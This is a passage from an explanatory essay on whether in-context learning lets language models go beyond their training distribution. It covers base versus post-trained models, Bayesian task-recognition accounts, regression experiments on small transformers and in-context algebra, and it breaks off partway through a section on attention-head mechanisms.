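# In-context learning beyond the training distribution, and what tests of base models show

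## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train one on a large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit. In-context learning occurs after training, when the text supplied to the model can change what it does while its weights stay fixed. Given a few worked examples, a rule or the definition of a made-up word, the model continues in a way that fits them.

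There are two disputes about this ability. The first is whether a model can build something from its context that its training never supplied, or whether the context only picks out things the model already had. The second is whether test results carry over to the product the public uses, since researchers often test models after only the first stage of training and the product is heavily modified after that.

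### One question put to a model three ways

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. For a text $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ the model computes

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Pretraining lowers the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training text, so the penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. The result of this stage is a base model. Its training objective treats a question like any other stretch of text.

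Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base. The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, then to John McCain, a deadline under a gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and some calendar facts about 2009. This is raw completion, meaning text that a base model produces from an input with no instructions or worked examples. A tester who reads only the first three words will mark the model correct because they give the right name, but one who wants an answer to a question may well mark it wrong.

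Base models answer other bare questions less well. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), they commonly repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a form that people find unhelpful. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described such a case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page.

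Suppose someone puts three finished lines above Lambert's unfinished one: "The president of France in 2006 was Jacques Chirac"; "The chancellor of Germany in 2006 was Angela Merkel"; "The prime minister of Britain in 2006 was Tony Blair." The most likely continuation should now be a name and a line break, as in the finished lines, even though the model's weights have not changed. The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token. The prompt is the part of the context that a user or tester supplies, and a few-shot prompt is one that contains a few solved examples. Lin and colleagues took this further, using a paragraph of standing instructions followed by three fixed examples in a polished style to get base models to answer many kinds of requests in the manner of an assistant.

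The third way is to change the model. Lambert gives the same opening words to Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, which responds in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. Post-training is further training of a base model, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of questions with good answers. Preference tuning pushes the model towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. All three change the model's weights, unlike the three lines about European leaders. The deployed system that people use adds standing instructions, a budget for reasoning before it answers, tools such as web search, and safeguards.

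The name "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, though they credited earlier work with the practice. They described learning as two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights and the model picks up a broad range of skills. In the inner loop, the model uses those skills to adapt to the task within a single input. They called a prompt zero-shot if it held only an instruction, one-shot if it added one demonstration, and few-shot if it held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses the two-loop description. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built CL-bench, a benchmark of long, unfamiliar documents, use the term more narrowly. They keep "in-context learning" for picking up simple patterns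 from examples and use "context learning" when a model must absorb new knowledge. The wider usage of "in-context learning" covers both, because it includes learning from examples, instructions and facts.

### Beyond the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of texts that the training data came from, along with how frequent each text is. A model can go beyond this distribution in at least three senses, some much more impressive than others.

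The weakest form of novelty is a new string of a familiar kind. There may be no existing limerick about a tax inspector in Ghent, but a distribution that contains limericks could easily have produced one. Such a limerick would be outside the training sample but still within the distribution.

Understanding a new combination of familiar parts requires more. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives the example of an "aphid-sized accordion". Aphids, accordions and comparisons of size are all common in print, but the three together are presumably very rare. Anyone who knows the parts can still work out that the instrument would be hard to play.

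In the strongest sense, a task is beyond the training distribution when it involves a kind of relation or function on which the model never trained. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come close to testing this directly. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, placed some Python functions in its context and asked for new ones. Its correct solutions were all simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the context held a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model changed a plus to a minus to write the function that moves them back. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest an understanding of inverse functions. A sceptic can reply that books available in 1930 already covered ciphers and explained that subtraction undoes addition, so only the notation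 was new. The filter also let some later documents into the training data, and the model learned some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany from them.

Showing that a function is new in kind is much harder with an ordinary model, because the claim covers all of the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Developers can search the data, but mostly for matching strings. When Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their own test items, they flagged 45% of the examples in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Checking by hand, they found 132 of the test's items in the training data in a different format. Such a search can show that an item is a new string, but not that the function behind it is new, since the same function may occur in different words.

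Researchers get around this either by training small models on data they generated themselves or by inventing test material. Dou and colleagues took the second approach. Their experts made up content (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real content, or collected very recent and specialised documents. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the answers were not in the weights. This check doesn't test whether the weights contained the general form of a legal code, which they very probably did.

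There is also a conceptual problem that more data would not solve. Whether a function counts as a new kind or as a new combination of familiar parts depends on what one takes the parts to be. If the parts are small enough, any function that a person can write down is a combination of familiar ones. A claim that a model has gone beyond its training therefore has to state in what respect it has done so.

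### Meaning as a web of inferences

A model might use its context to build semantic structure, a system of relations among words or symbols that determines what may be inferred from each. The idea comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory in the philosophy of mind that a word's meaning consists largely of its inferential relations to other words.

Piantadosi and Hill apply the theory to language models, and their main example is the postage stamp. None of a stamp's physical features is essential. Stamps could be glass, or larger than a house, or (for intelligent ants) a scent. The concept rests on people paying for the thing and attaching it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. It also changes when related concepts change. Once credit cards had become a form of payment, everybody knew without being told that a card could buy stamps. The equation $f = m \cdot a$ is a purer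 example. It does not quite define force, mass or acceleration, but it relates each to the other two, and most people who use it could say little about what the terms ultimately refer to.

On this view, a prompt could give a word a meaning just by relating it to other words. Suppose a prompt states that every blick is a torve and that no torve floats. If a model then denies that blicks float and concludes that a floating object is not a blick, it has given "blick" a small inferential role that no training text contained. The role is modest because it combines class membership and exclusion, which are among the most common relations in any language, in a new way without adding a new kind of relation. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) appeal to the same theory for an experiment that gives familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" arbitrary new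 neighbours on a grid.

Some philosophers and linguists require more than this for meaning. In a 2020 thought experiment that Piantadosi and Hill recount, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that an octopus might learn to use human words correctly by eavesdropping on two people's conversation, but still could not pick out the coconut from a row of objects. The octopus lacks reference, the tie between a word and the thing it stands for, and a model trained only on text would lack it too. Reference matters because truth depends on it. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, whether "The evening star is a planet" is true depends on which object "the evening star" refers to.

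Piantadosi and Hill answer that "justice" is meaningful even though it has no discernible referent; they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Others accept that meaning requires reference and say that models have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community with a history of using his name, and that models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

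Experiments with invented words can show whether a model draws the right inferences, but they do not settle this disagreement. Someone who sides with Bender and Koller can accept every such result and still deny that drawing the right inferences amounts to grasping meaning.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues said they did not know whether few-shot prompts taught GPT-3 anything. They described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch, and guessed that different tasks fall at different points on it. They thought that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, but that GPT-3 might learn to use an invented word from the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory of the recognition end of this spectrum, in which the model infers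 from the examples which of the concepts behind its training documents they share.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the two ends into definitions that one can test. Take a prompt with $K$ example inputs $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, say film reviews marked positive or negative. A model relies on task recognition alone if

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big).$$

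The prediction stays the same if we discard the information about which label belonged to which review. Having reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" in the prompt is enough for the model to apply a skill it already has. In task learning, by contrast, the model uses the input-label pairs to learn a mapping it did not have before.

To separate the two, Pan and colleagues tested three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. In one condition they drew the example labels at random, so that only recognition could help. Scores stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples, but even the smallest models beat chance. A GPT-3 model with 350 million weights did so by about ten points with eight examples. In another condition they removed every description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, assigned afresh for each prompt.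 Small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the test scored as well as they had with ordinary labels. Improvement was slower on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the task nearest to semantic structure.

The large models learned that "0" stood for praise in this prompt. The difference between praise and complaint was already in their weights, so only the label was new. Pan and colleagues concede something similar in their limitations section. They say a model may map the patterns in a prompt back to concepts from pretraining, which would make their "task learning" an advanced form of recognition.

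The distinction seems to correspond to a difference inside the models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Neither result shows how new a mapping can be before the learning heads fail.

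### Two claims that can come apart

Two claims are at issue, and either could be true while the other is false. The first is that context lets a model construct structure that its training data did not contain. The second is that tests of base models misstate what deployed systems can do. People can easily confuse the two when they argue about a base model that has failed a test. One side concludes that language models cannot construct anything new, and the other replies that this was the wrong model to test.

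Suppose that base models build new structure from whatever they read, including the bare text of a test item, and that post-training changes little except the tone of the answers. Context would then be constructive, and testing a base model would show this accurately. Now suppose instead that every ability is already in the weights after pretraining, and that prompts and post-training only bring it out. Context would then not be constructive, but raw completion would still miss much of what the deployed system can do.

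That second picture is close to how OpenAI presented InstructGPT, its post-trained version of GPT-3. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Lambert has defended a similar view under the name of elicitation. The term covers any choice of prompt, sampling, tools or tuning that brings out what a model can do. He now thinks the view probably holds only for lighter post-training, since leading developers spend a growing share of their computation on reinforcement learning. If heavy post-training adds new abilities, base-model tests become a poorer guide to deployed systems for a reason unrelated to context.

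A base model's score can overestimate a deployed system's performance as well as underestimate it. OpenAI also reported that training on customers' requests alone made its models worse at some academic language tasks, and a deployed system may refuse a request that a base model would continue.

The two claims also call for different experiments. Testing the claim about construction requires control over what the model has already seen. Testing the claim about measurement only requires holding the question fixed while varying the prompt or the model version. A higher score after a few solved examples is evidence that the test without examples understated the model's ability. It is weak evidence of construction, because the examples may have done no more than the three lines about European leaders, which contained no information about who governed the United States.

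## Small models trained on known functions, and the theory behind them

The surest way to control what a model has already seen is to generate all of its training data. Several research groups have done this by training small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence comes from one function $f$ and has the form

$$x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_n, f(x_n), x_{n+1}.$$

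The model has to predict $f(x_{n+1})$. The function changes from one sequence to the next, so the model can infer it only from the pairs in the context. A task here means a function, and the training distribution is the procedure the researchers used to draw functions at random. They can tell exactly whether that procedure could have produced a given test function.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this work in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Their simplest functions were linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of numbers and $w$ is a list of coefficients that the model never sees. With two coefficients, the pairs $(1,0) \to 3$ and $(0,1) \to -2$ fix $w$ as $(3,-2)$, so the right answer for $(2,1)$ is 4. The trained transformers predicted the values of linear functions that had not occurred in training about as accurately as least squares, the optimal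 textbook method. Transformers trained on decision trees or small neural networks matched or outperformed algorithms designed for those functions.

These test functions were only new examples of a familiar kind, because the same procedure generated both the training and test functions. The studies that bear on construction either change the procedure between training and test or restrict the training functions so heavily that most possible functions never appear in training.

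### A weighted average over familiar tasks

The Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues gives a definite prediction for such cases. Documents hang together over long stretches, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what sort of document it is continuing. On this account a few-shot prompt sets off the same inference, with the examples as evidence. Write $C$ for the examples in the context and $t$ for a task. An ideal Bayesian learner then predicts with

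$$p(y \mid x, C) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid C), \qquad p(t \mid C) \propto p(t) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, t).$$

The prior $p(t)$ is how common task $t$ was in training. Each example multiplies a task's weight by the probability of that example under the task. The prediction is the weighted average of all the tasks' predictions.

Suppose there are only two tasks, with priors of 0.01 and 0.99, and each example is four times as likely under the rare task as under the common one. The odds of the rare task start at 1 to 99 and quadruple with every example, so its probability rises from 1% to about 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and, after five examples, 91%. A handful of examples can therefore bring out a skill that rarely appeared in training. But no number of examples can raise the probability of a task whose prior is zero, because zero multiplied by four is still zero.

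Whether this reduces all in-context learning to task recognition depends on how much the prior covers. If it covers every possible list of coefficients, the weighted average becomes a form of regression, and picking one function out of infinitely many looks a lot like learning it. Much of the disagreement among the regression studies is about how wide a trained transformer's prior is, compared with the tasks in its training data.

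Xie and colleagues supported their account with a small artificial dataset of text. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context after training on it. The models also shared some oddities of large language models. The order of the examples affected their performance, and they sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes several later Bayesian accounts, including one that treats in-context learning as a kind of topic modelling.

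There is also evidence that the Bayesian account does not accurately describe large models. If a Bayesian learner adds examples to its context by sampling from its own predictions, those predictions should not drift on average, because it has received no new information. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which large language models violated this condition, called the martingale property. A model that violates it could still behave roughly like a Bayesian learner, so the account may hold as an approximation.

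### Choosing among the functions in the training mix

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a model on a mixture of two families of functions. Half the sequences came from dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients are non-zero, and half from sparse ones with only two non-zero coefficients. A learner that can tell a function is sparse needs far fewer examples to determine it. With 16 examples, too few to determine 20 free coefficients, the model trained on the mixture did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so it was selecting the right family with almost no extra examples. A model trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, and a model trained only on dense functions did poorly on sparse ones, although both families are linear.

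On functions with about four non-zero coefficients, the mixed-trained model's predictions fell between those of the two specialists, which suggested that transformers might be able to blend what they had learned. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this with function families that are easier to tell apart. They trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, then gave it weighted sums of a line and a wave. The model predicted pure lines and pure waves well. Its predictions were also reasonable when one component dominated the sum, since the sum was then close to a pure line or wave. When both components contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic.

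They also tried sine waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1 and very rarely fell below 0.01 or rose above 5. Predictions stayed good at somewhat rare frequencies but got much worse at frequencies that were practically absent from training.

The Bayesian account fits the successful selection. It also fits the failure on sums, because a sum of a line and a wave had a prior of zero. It fits the erratic predictions less well, because a Bayesian learner that allowed for a little noise would have settled on the closest line or wave.

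### Preferring whichever function fits best

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what models do with types of functions they weren't trained on. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, each on one of three families: linear functions of 20 numbers, quadratic functions (linear in the squares of those numbers) and small two-layer neural networks. Then they tested every model on all three.

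Each model reached almost zero error on its own family. On the others, its error approached that of a function from its own family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions treated quadratic data roughly as if it were linear. The linear and quadratic models' error also spiked at exactly 20 examples, the number of coefficients. Wang and colleagues treat that spike as a distinctive mark of linear regression.

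They then trained one model on all three families and tested it on four others: square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a different internal formula. On each, it did about as well as the best model trained on a single family. Wang and colleagues call this the low-test-error preference. "Test error" here means the error a pretrained function makes on the examples in the context, so the preference is for the function that fits those examples best.

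They also proved a version of it for a simplified case in which the training tasks are clusters of noisy linear functions. Let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ be the shares of two clusters in training and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ and $\tilde\pi_\beta$ their weights once the model has the context. Then

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\, \exp\big(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w\big).$$

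The term $\Psi_w$ favours the cluster whose function has the lower error on the examples, and $\Psi_\mu$ favours the one whose training inputs look more like the inputs in the context. This has the same form as the odds in the worked example, with the quadrupling replaced by a factor that depends on fit. The theorem describes a predictor that has fully minimised its pretraining loss, but real transformers sometimes don't reach that minimum.

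Arbitrary labels, the earlier test of task learning, gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues trained models to compute a linear function, round the result to a class and output that class's label. The labels changed from one context to the next. Training on a wider range of labels helped the models use labels they had never seen. The wider range didn't help when the underlying function was quadratic, even though the context contained the correct labels to copy. The models had generalised the step of finding a similar example and reusing its label.

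Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments used language models pretrained on ordinary text. In one, every sentence could be sorted by sentiment, by subject or by continent, and the labels were meaningless strings. With more examples, the model's answers increasingly followed the criterion the examples used. In the other, they sorted words into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each word inside Meta's Llama-3-8B. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples, though it did well when it only had to copy labels from repeated pairs. A small transformer trained on a scaled-down version of the rule-based task solved it, so the task is learnable. But no writer has ever grouped words by those numbers, so failure on this task is weak evidence about rules that a person might put in a prompt.

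### How many training tasks it takes

The best-known positive result concerns the number of training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed set of $M$ linear functions, each with eight coefficients, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and trained a transformer only on those. They then tested it on new functions from the same distribution.

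For this set-up they could write down two ideal learners. One is Bayesian with the training list as its prior. After $k$ examples it weights each function $w^{(i)}$ on the list in proportion to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the $y$ values. They set it to 0.25, so an example on which one function's squared error is 0.7 lower than another's multiplies the odds by about four. The other ideal learner is ridge regression, which computes

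$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

from the inputs $X$ and outputs $y$ in the context. It makes no reference to the list at all. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian, but with a prior that covers every possible set of coefficients.

Up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the learner tied to the list, performing very well on the list and badly on anything else. With more functions, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it came to outperform the learner tied to the list on new functions. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more sequences per function moved the model's predictions back towards those of the learner tied to the list below this threshold, and closer to ridge regression above it.

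Strictly speaking, this contradicts the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training list would give any new set of coefficients zero probability, yet the transformer recovered such sets. It therefore did not minimise its training loss, since a learner restricted to the list would have scored better on the training functions. A plausible reading is that a long list takes more capacity to store than a general rule, so a limited model ends up with the rule. Other results in the same paper fit this reading. Adding layers or making them wider raised the threshold, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered it.

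Wang and colleagues dispute how far the test functions used by Raventós and colleagues departed from the training functions. They point out that both came from the same Gaussian distribution, so the only gap between them was that the training list was finite. To see whether more tasks would help across a larger gap, they trained models on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 linear functions and tested them on quadratic functions and small neural networks. Increasing the number of training functions from 1,000 to 1,000,000 did not improve the results. Raventós and colleagues have shown that a transformer can go beyond the particular functions it trained on, but their phrase "fundamentally new tasks" is too strong for functions that differ only in their coefficients.

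### Covering part of the space

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) left one large gap in the space of training functions, whereas a list of 30,000 functions scattered evenly over the whole space leaves only small ones. It used linear functions whose ten coefficients form a vector of fixed length, so each function is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training functions came only from a cap around one pole, and the angle $\phi$ from the pole to the edge of the cap set the cap's size. Test functions came from narrow bands at every distance from the pole, up to almost the opposite side.

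With caps narrower than about 120°, the models were accurate inside the cap and worse outside it, although those with caps of 45° or more retained some ability there. With wider caps, they were about equally accurate everywhere. A Bayesian learner with the cap as its prior can't achieve this, because it gives zero probability to every $w$ outside the cap. The best it can do is choose the point in the cap nearest to the true function, and the transformers beat it on the far side of the sphere.

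The gap is smaller than the angle suggests. A 120° cap covers three-quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions. Still, the missing region holds the functions least like those at the centre of the cap, with every coefficient close to the negative of its value there. The threshold also stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the missing region is a quarter of the sphere, and Goddard and colleagues found the same threshold with two, three and ten layers. It moved to about 135° with either noisy data or a yes-or-no classification task.

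With few examples in context, narrow-cap models beat ordinary least squares on functions inside their own caps, because they had effectively learned which functions to expect. Wide-cap models performed more like least squares throughout.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the width of the cap and the number of distinct training functions, from 4 to 2,048. Models with too few functions for the size of their cap failed even on new functions inside it. Models with enough functions in a narrow cap could handle new functions only inside that cap. Only models with both many functions and a wide cap could handle the whole sphere.

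### The match between training and test tasks

Two later studies give formulas instead of such thresholds, but for a much simpler model. Both use linear attention, a simplified transformer layer that mathematicians can analyse exactly.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, start from coefficients confined to a subspace, a flat slice through the full space of possible coefficients. Suppose the slice has $r$ dimensions and the test functions come from another slice tilted away from it by an angle $\theta$. With unlimited examples, the expected squared error is

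$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2.$$

This happens because the model has learned to ignore directions that never mattered in training, so it discards the part of a test function that lies in them. With $r = 5$ and no noise, a tilt of 30° gives an error of 1.25. At 90° the error is 5, which is no better than always predicting zero.

The outcome changes if the training functions come from two such slices at right angles. No single training function mixes the two, but the model can now handle every slice between them. With no noise and $r = 5$, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.5 for contexts of 100 examples. The result depends on the span of the training functions, which is everything one can build by scaling and adding them. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a full GPT-2-style transformer. Training it on multiples of a single cosine wave didn't prepare it for other cosines, but training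 it on three cosines, one at a time, prepared it for mixtures of all three. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise reports low error for GPT-2 across the span of three families of nonlinear functions.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, allow training to cover some directions more strongly than others. Their exact formula splits the error into a general part and a misalignment part, which grows when the test functions depend on directions that were weak in training. If the training functions vary four times as much along one direction as along another, the simplest version of the misalignment measure is four times as high for test functions wholly along the weak direction as for those along the strong one. The full version also accounts for the limited number of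 tasks, the length of the context and noise.

More training tasks can therefore increase error. Error fell as the number of tasks grew when the training and test functions emphasised the same directions, but it could rise when the test functions lay along directions that were weak in training, presumably because the model learned more precisely how little those directions had mattered. Training on the test distribution also isn't always best, because with few tasks, concentrating the training functions on fewer directions could produce lower error on the broader test set.

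Letey and colleagues checked their measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention. It ranked the test distributions by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But the simple version in the example above reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from the idea that weakly covered directions are hard.

### Why some studies succeed and others fail

The positive and negative results mostly concern different changes.

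| Study | Training functions | Change at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | A finite list of linear functions | New coefficients from the same distribution | Near-optimal with a long enough list |
| Goddard and colleagues | Linear functions from one region | Coefficients outside the region | Success if the region is wide enough |
| Kwon and colleagues | Linear functions from one or more slices | Slices at other angles | Success within the span only |
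| Letey and colleagues | Linear functions, some directions stronger | A different emphasis on directions | Error follows misalignment |
| Yadlowsky and colleagues | Lines and sine waves | Sums of a line and a wave | Erratic unless one dominates |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 1,000,000 linear functions | Quadratic functions and small networks | No gain from more tasks |

In the first four rows, the form of the function stays fixed and only its coefficients change. A general method for that form, such as least squares, works for any coefficients, and a model can learn such a method if its training is varied enough. In the last two rows, the form itself changes, and least squares on the original inputs gives the wrong answer however well the model has learned it. Goddard and colleagues make much the same distinction, describing their own test as a change in which tasks appear and Yadlowsky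 and colleagues' test as a change in how outputs depend on the context.

Transformers have also failed on purely linear functions in two studies. When Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the distribution of the inputs $x$, the transformers failed to adapt. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs were too uniform, and they found a noisy improvement with more varied inputs. Hill, Eyre and Creager tested coefficients at right angles to all those used in training, and the transformers failed there too, as the formula of Kwon and colleagues predicts for a tilt of 90°.

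Span doesn't seem to be enough to explain the conflicting findings in general, though Kwon and colleagues hope it will. Directions within even a narrow cap on the sphere can be combined to form any other direction, yet the narrow-cap models of Goddard and colleagues failed outside the cap. Wang and colleagues trained a model on several families of functions, including linear and quadratic ones. The sum of a linear and a quadratic function lies within the span of those two families, but the model did no better on such sums than the best single-family model. Perhaps it is easy to add three fixed cosines but hard to add functions from two families with 20 coefficients each. None of these studies tested this by varying the number of components.

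The sums of lines and waves are less of a problem for the span account. Two sine waves of different frequencies don't add up to a third sine wave, so the span of sine waves is far larger than the family itself, and no realistic amount of training on single waves would cover it.

### What linear functions leave out

None of the thresholds carries over to language. Linear functions have a natural measure of similarity, the angle between their coefficients, but Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to measure similarity between more general tasks. Nobody can say whether web text covers the equivalent of 60° or 150° of the tasks that people might put in a prompt. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rises for larger models, but we can't use this to predict how large language models behave, because they have more room to memorise their training data but also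 train on far more varied material.

The prompts also differ. A regression model trains only on solved examples in the same format as the test, and it must answer immediately. Raventós and colleagues note that the text used to pretrain language models contains very few examples in such a format. But a prompt in ordinary language can state the rule that a regression model would have to infer, such as "multiply the first number by three and subtract twice the second," and a language model can write out intermediate steps before answering.

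Linear functions also have no semantic structure. Finding the coefficients $(3, -2)$ doesn't support the kind of conclusions drawn about blicks and torves, where one statement about a new word settles several others. The inputs also keep their ordinary meaning, so 3 means 3 in every sequence. Experiments with in-context algebra drop this assumption.

The failures on sums are perhaps the easiest results to overgeneralize. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained their model on lines and on waves, but never on sequences that combined them, so its training didn't reward combining. Ordinary text combines familiar concepts in almost every sentence. A language model could have learned from it how to combine concepts in general, in which case combining "aphid-sized" with "accordion" would be a new instance of a very familiar task.

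## Small models whose symbols take their meaning from the context

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) went further than the regression experiments in *In-Context Algebra* by changing what the symbols mean. They trained small transformers on equations between letters, where "a" might stand for one thing in one sequence and something unrelated in the next. A language model normally starts from an embedding, a stored list of numbers for each token that encodes much of its meaning. Because the letters change meaning between sequences, their embeddings can't help with the answer, and the model has to work out what each letter stands for from the equations in its context.

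### Letters that stand for group elements

Each letter stands for an element of a finite group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. One element, the identity, leaves every other element unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The operation must also be associative, meaning $(xy)z = x(yz)$. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. If the clock has only the hours 0, 1 and 2, then 0 is the identity and 1 + 2 = 0.

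To make a training sequence, Todd and colleagues drew one or more groups at random, gave each element its own letter from a set of 16, and wrote out 200 random facts such as "ab = a". The groups were addition on clocks with 3 to 10 hours and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. They trained their main model, which had four layers, on ordinary next-token prediction.

Suppose the context contains the facts $ab = a$ and $aa = c$, and that a, b and c are the only letters in their group. Since b leaves a unchanged, b must be the identity. The product $ac$ must be one of the three letters. It can't be a or c, because $ab$ is already a, $aa$ is already c, and combining a with different elements always gives different results (the cancellation law). Therefore $ac = b$. The same reasoning fills in the other six products, so the two facts determine the whole table of nine. The blicks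 and torves allowed this kind of inference, unlike the linear functions.

The inference depends on there being no fourth letter. If a is 1, b is 0 and c is 2 on a clock with four hours, both facts still hold, but $ac$ is 3, which needs a fourth letter. The model therefore also has to work out which letters belong together. It needed more facts to do well on larger groups.

About 90% of the queries at the end of a 200-fact sequence can be answered by copying, so Todd and colleagues tested the model on products that did not appear in the context in either order. A model of the main size scored 99.4%. It can't have memorised the letter assignments for the larger groups. Eight elements can be assigned to 16 letters in about 519 million ways, and the models usually reached 99% within 75,000 training steps of 128 sequences each, or fewer than 10 million sequences.

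There are five different groups with eight elements. The model was trained on two of them, the eight-hour clock and the symmetries of the square, and was also nearly perfect on the other three. It had learned something more general than its training list, as did the models that Raventós and colleagues trained on long lists of linear functions.

### Copying, identity and cancellation

To find out how the model did this, Todd and colleagues wrote sequences that a particular strategy could solve, then altered the model's internal activity to see which parts mattered. They found that the model used three mechanisms besides repeating facts word for word.

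One mechanism is commutative copying, in which the model answers $b$ to $ac$ if the context contains $ca = b$. A single attention head in the last layer is responsible for most of this copying and most of the word-for-word copying. The head also promotes the reversed fact's answer in the symmetry groups, where the order often matters (turning a square and then flipping it differs from flipping it and then turning it), so it isn't applying a law. On such sequences, its preferred letter was correct only 32.5% of the time.

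The model recognises identity facts by combining two effects. For the query $bc$ in the three-letter example, one head raises the probability of both b and c, and another lowers that of b because the earlier fact $ab = a$ showed that b is the identity, which leaves c. Todd and colleagues triggered both effects artificially. They shifted the model's activity along one direction, which made it answer with one of the two letters in the query 99.2% of the time on products where neither was correct. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

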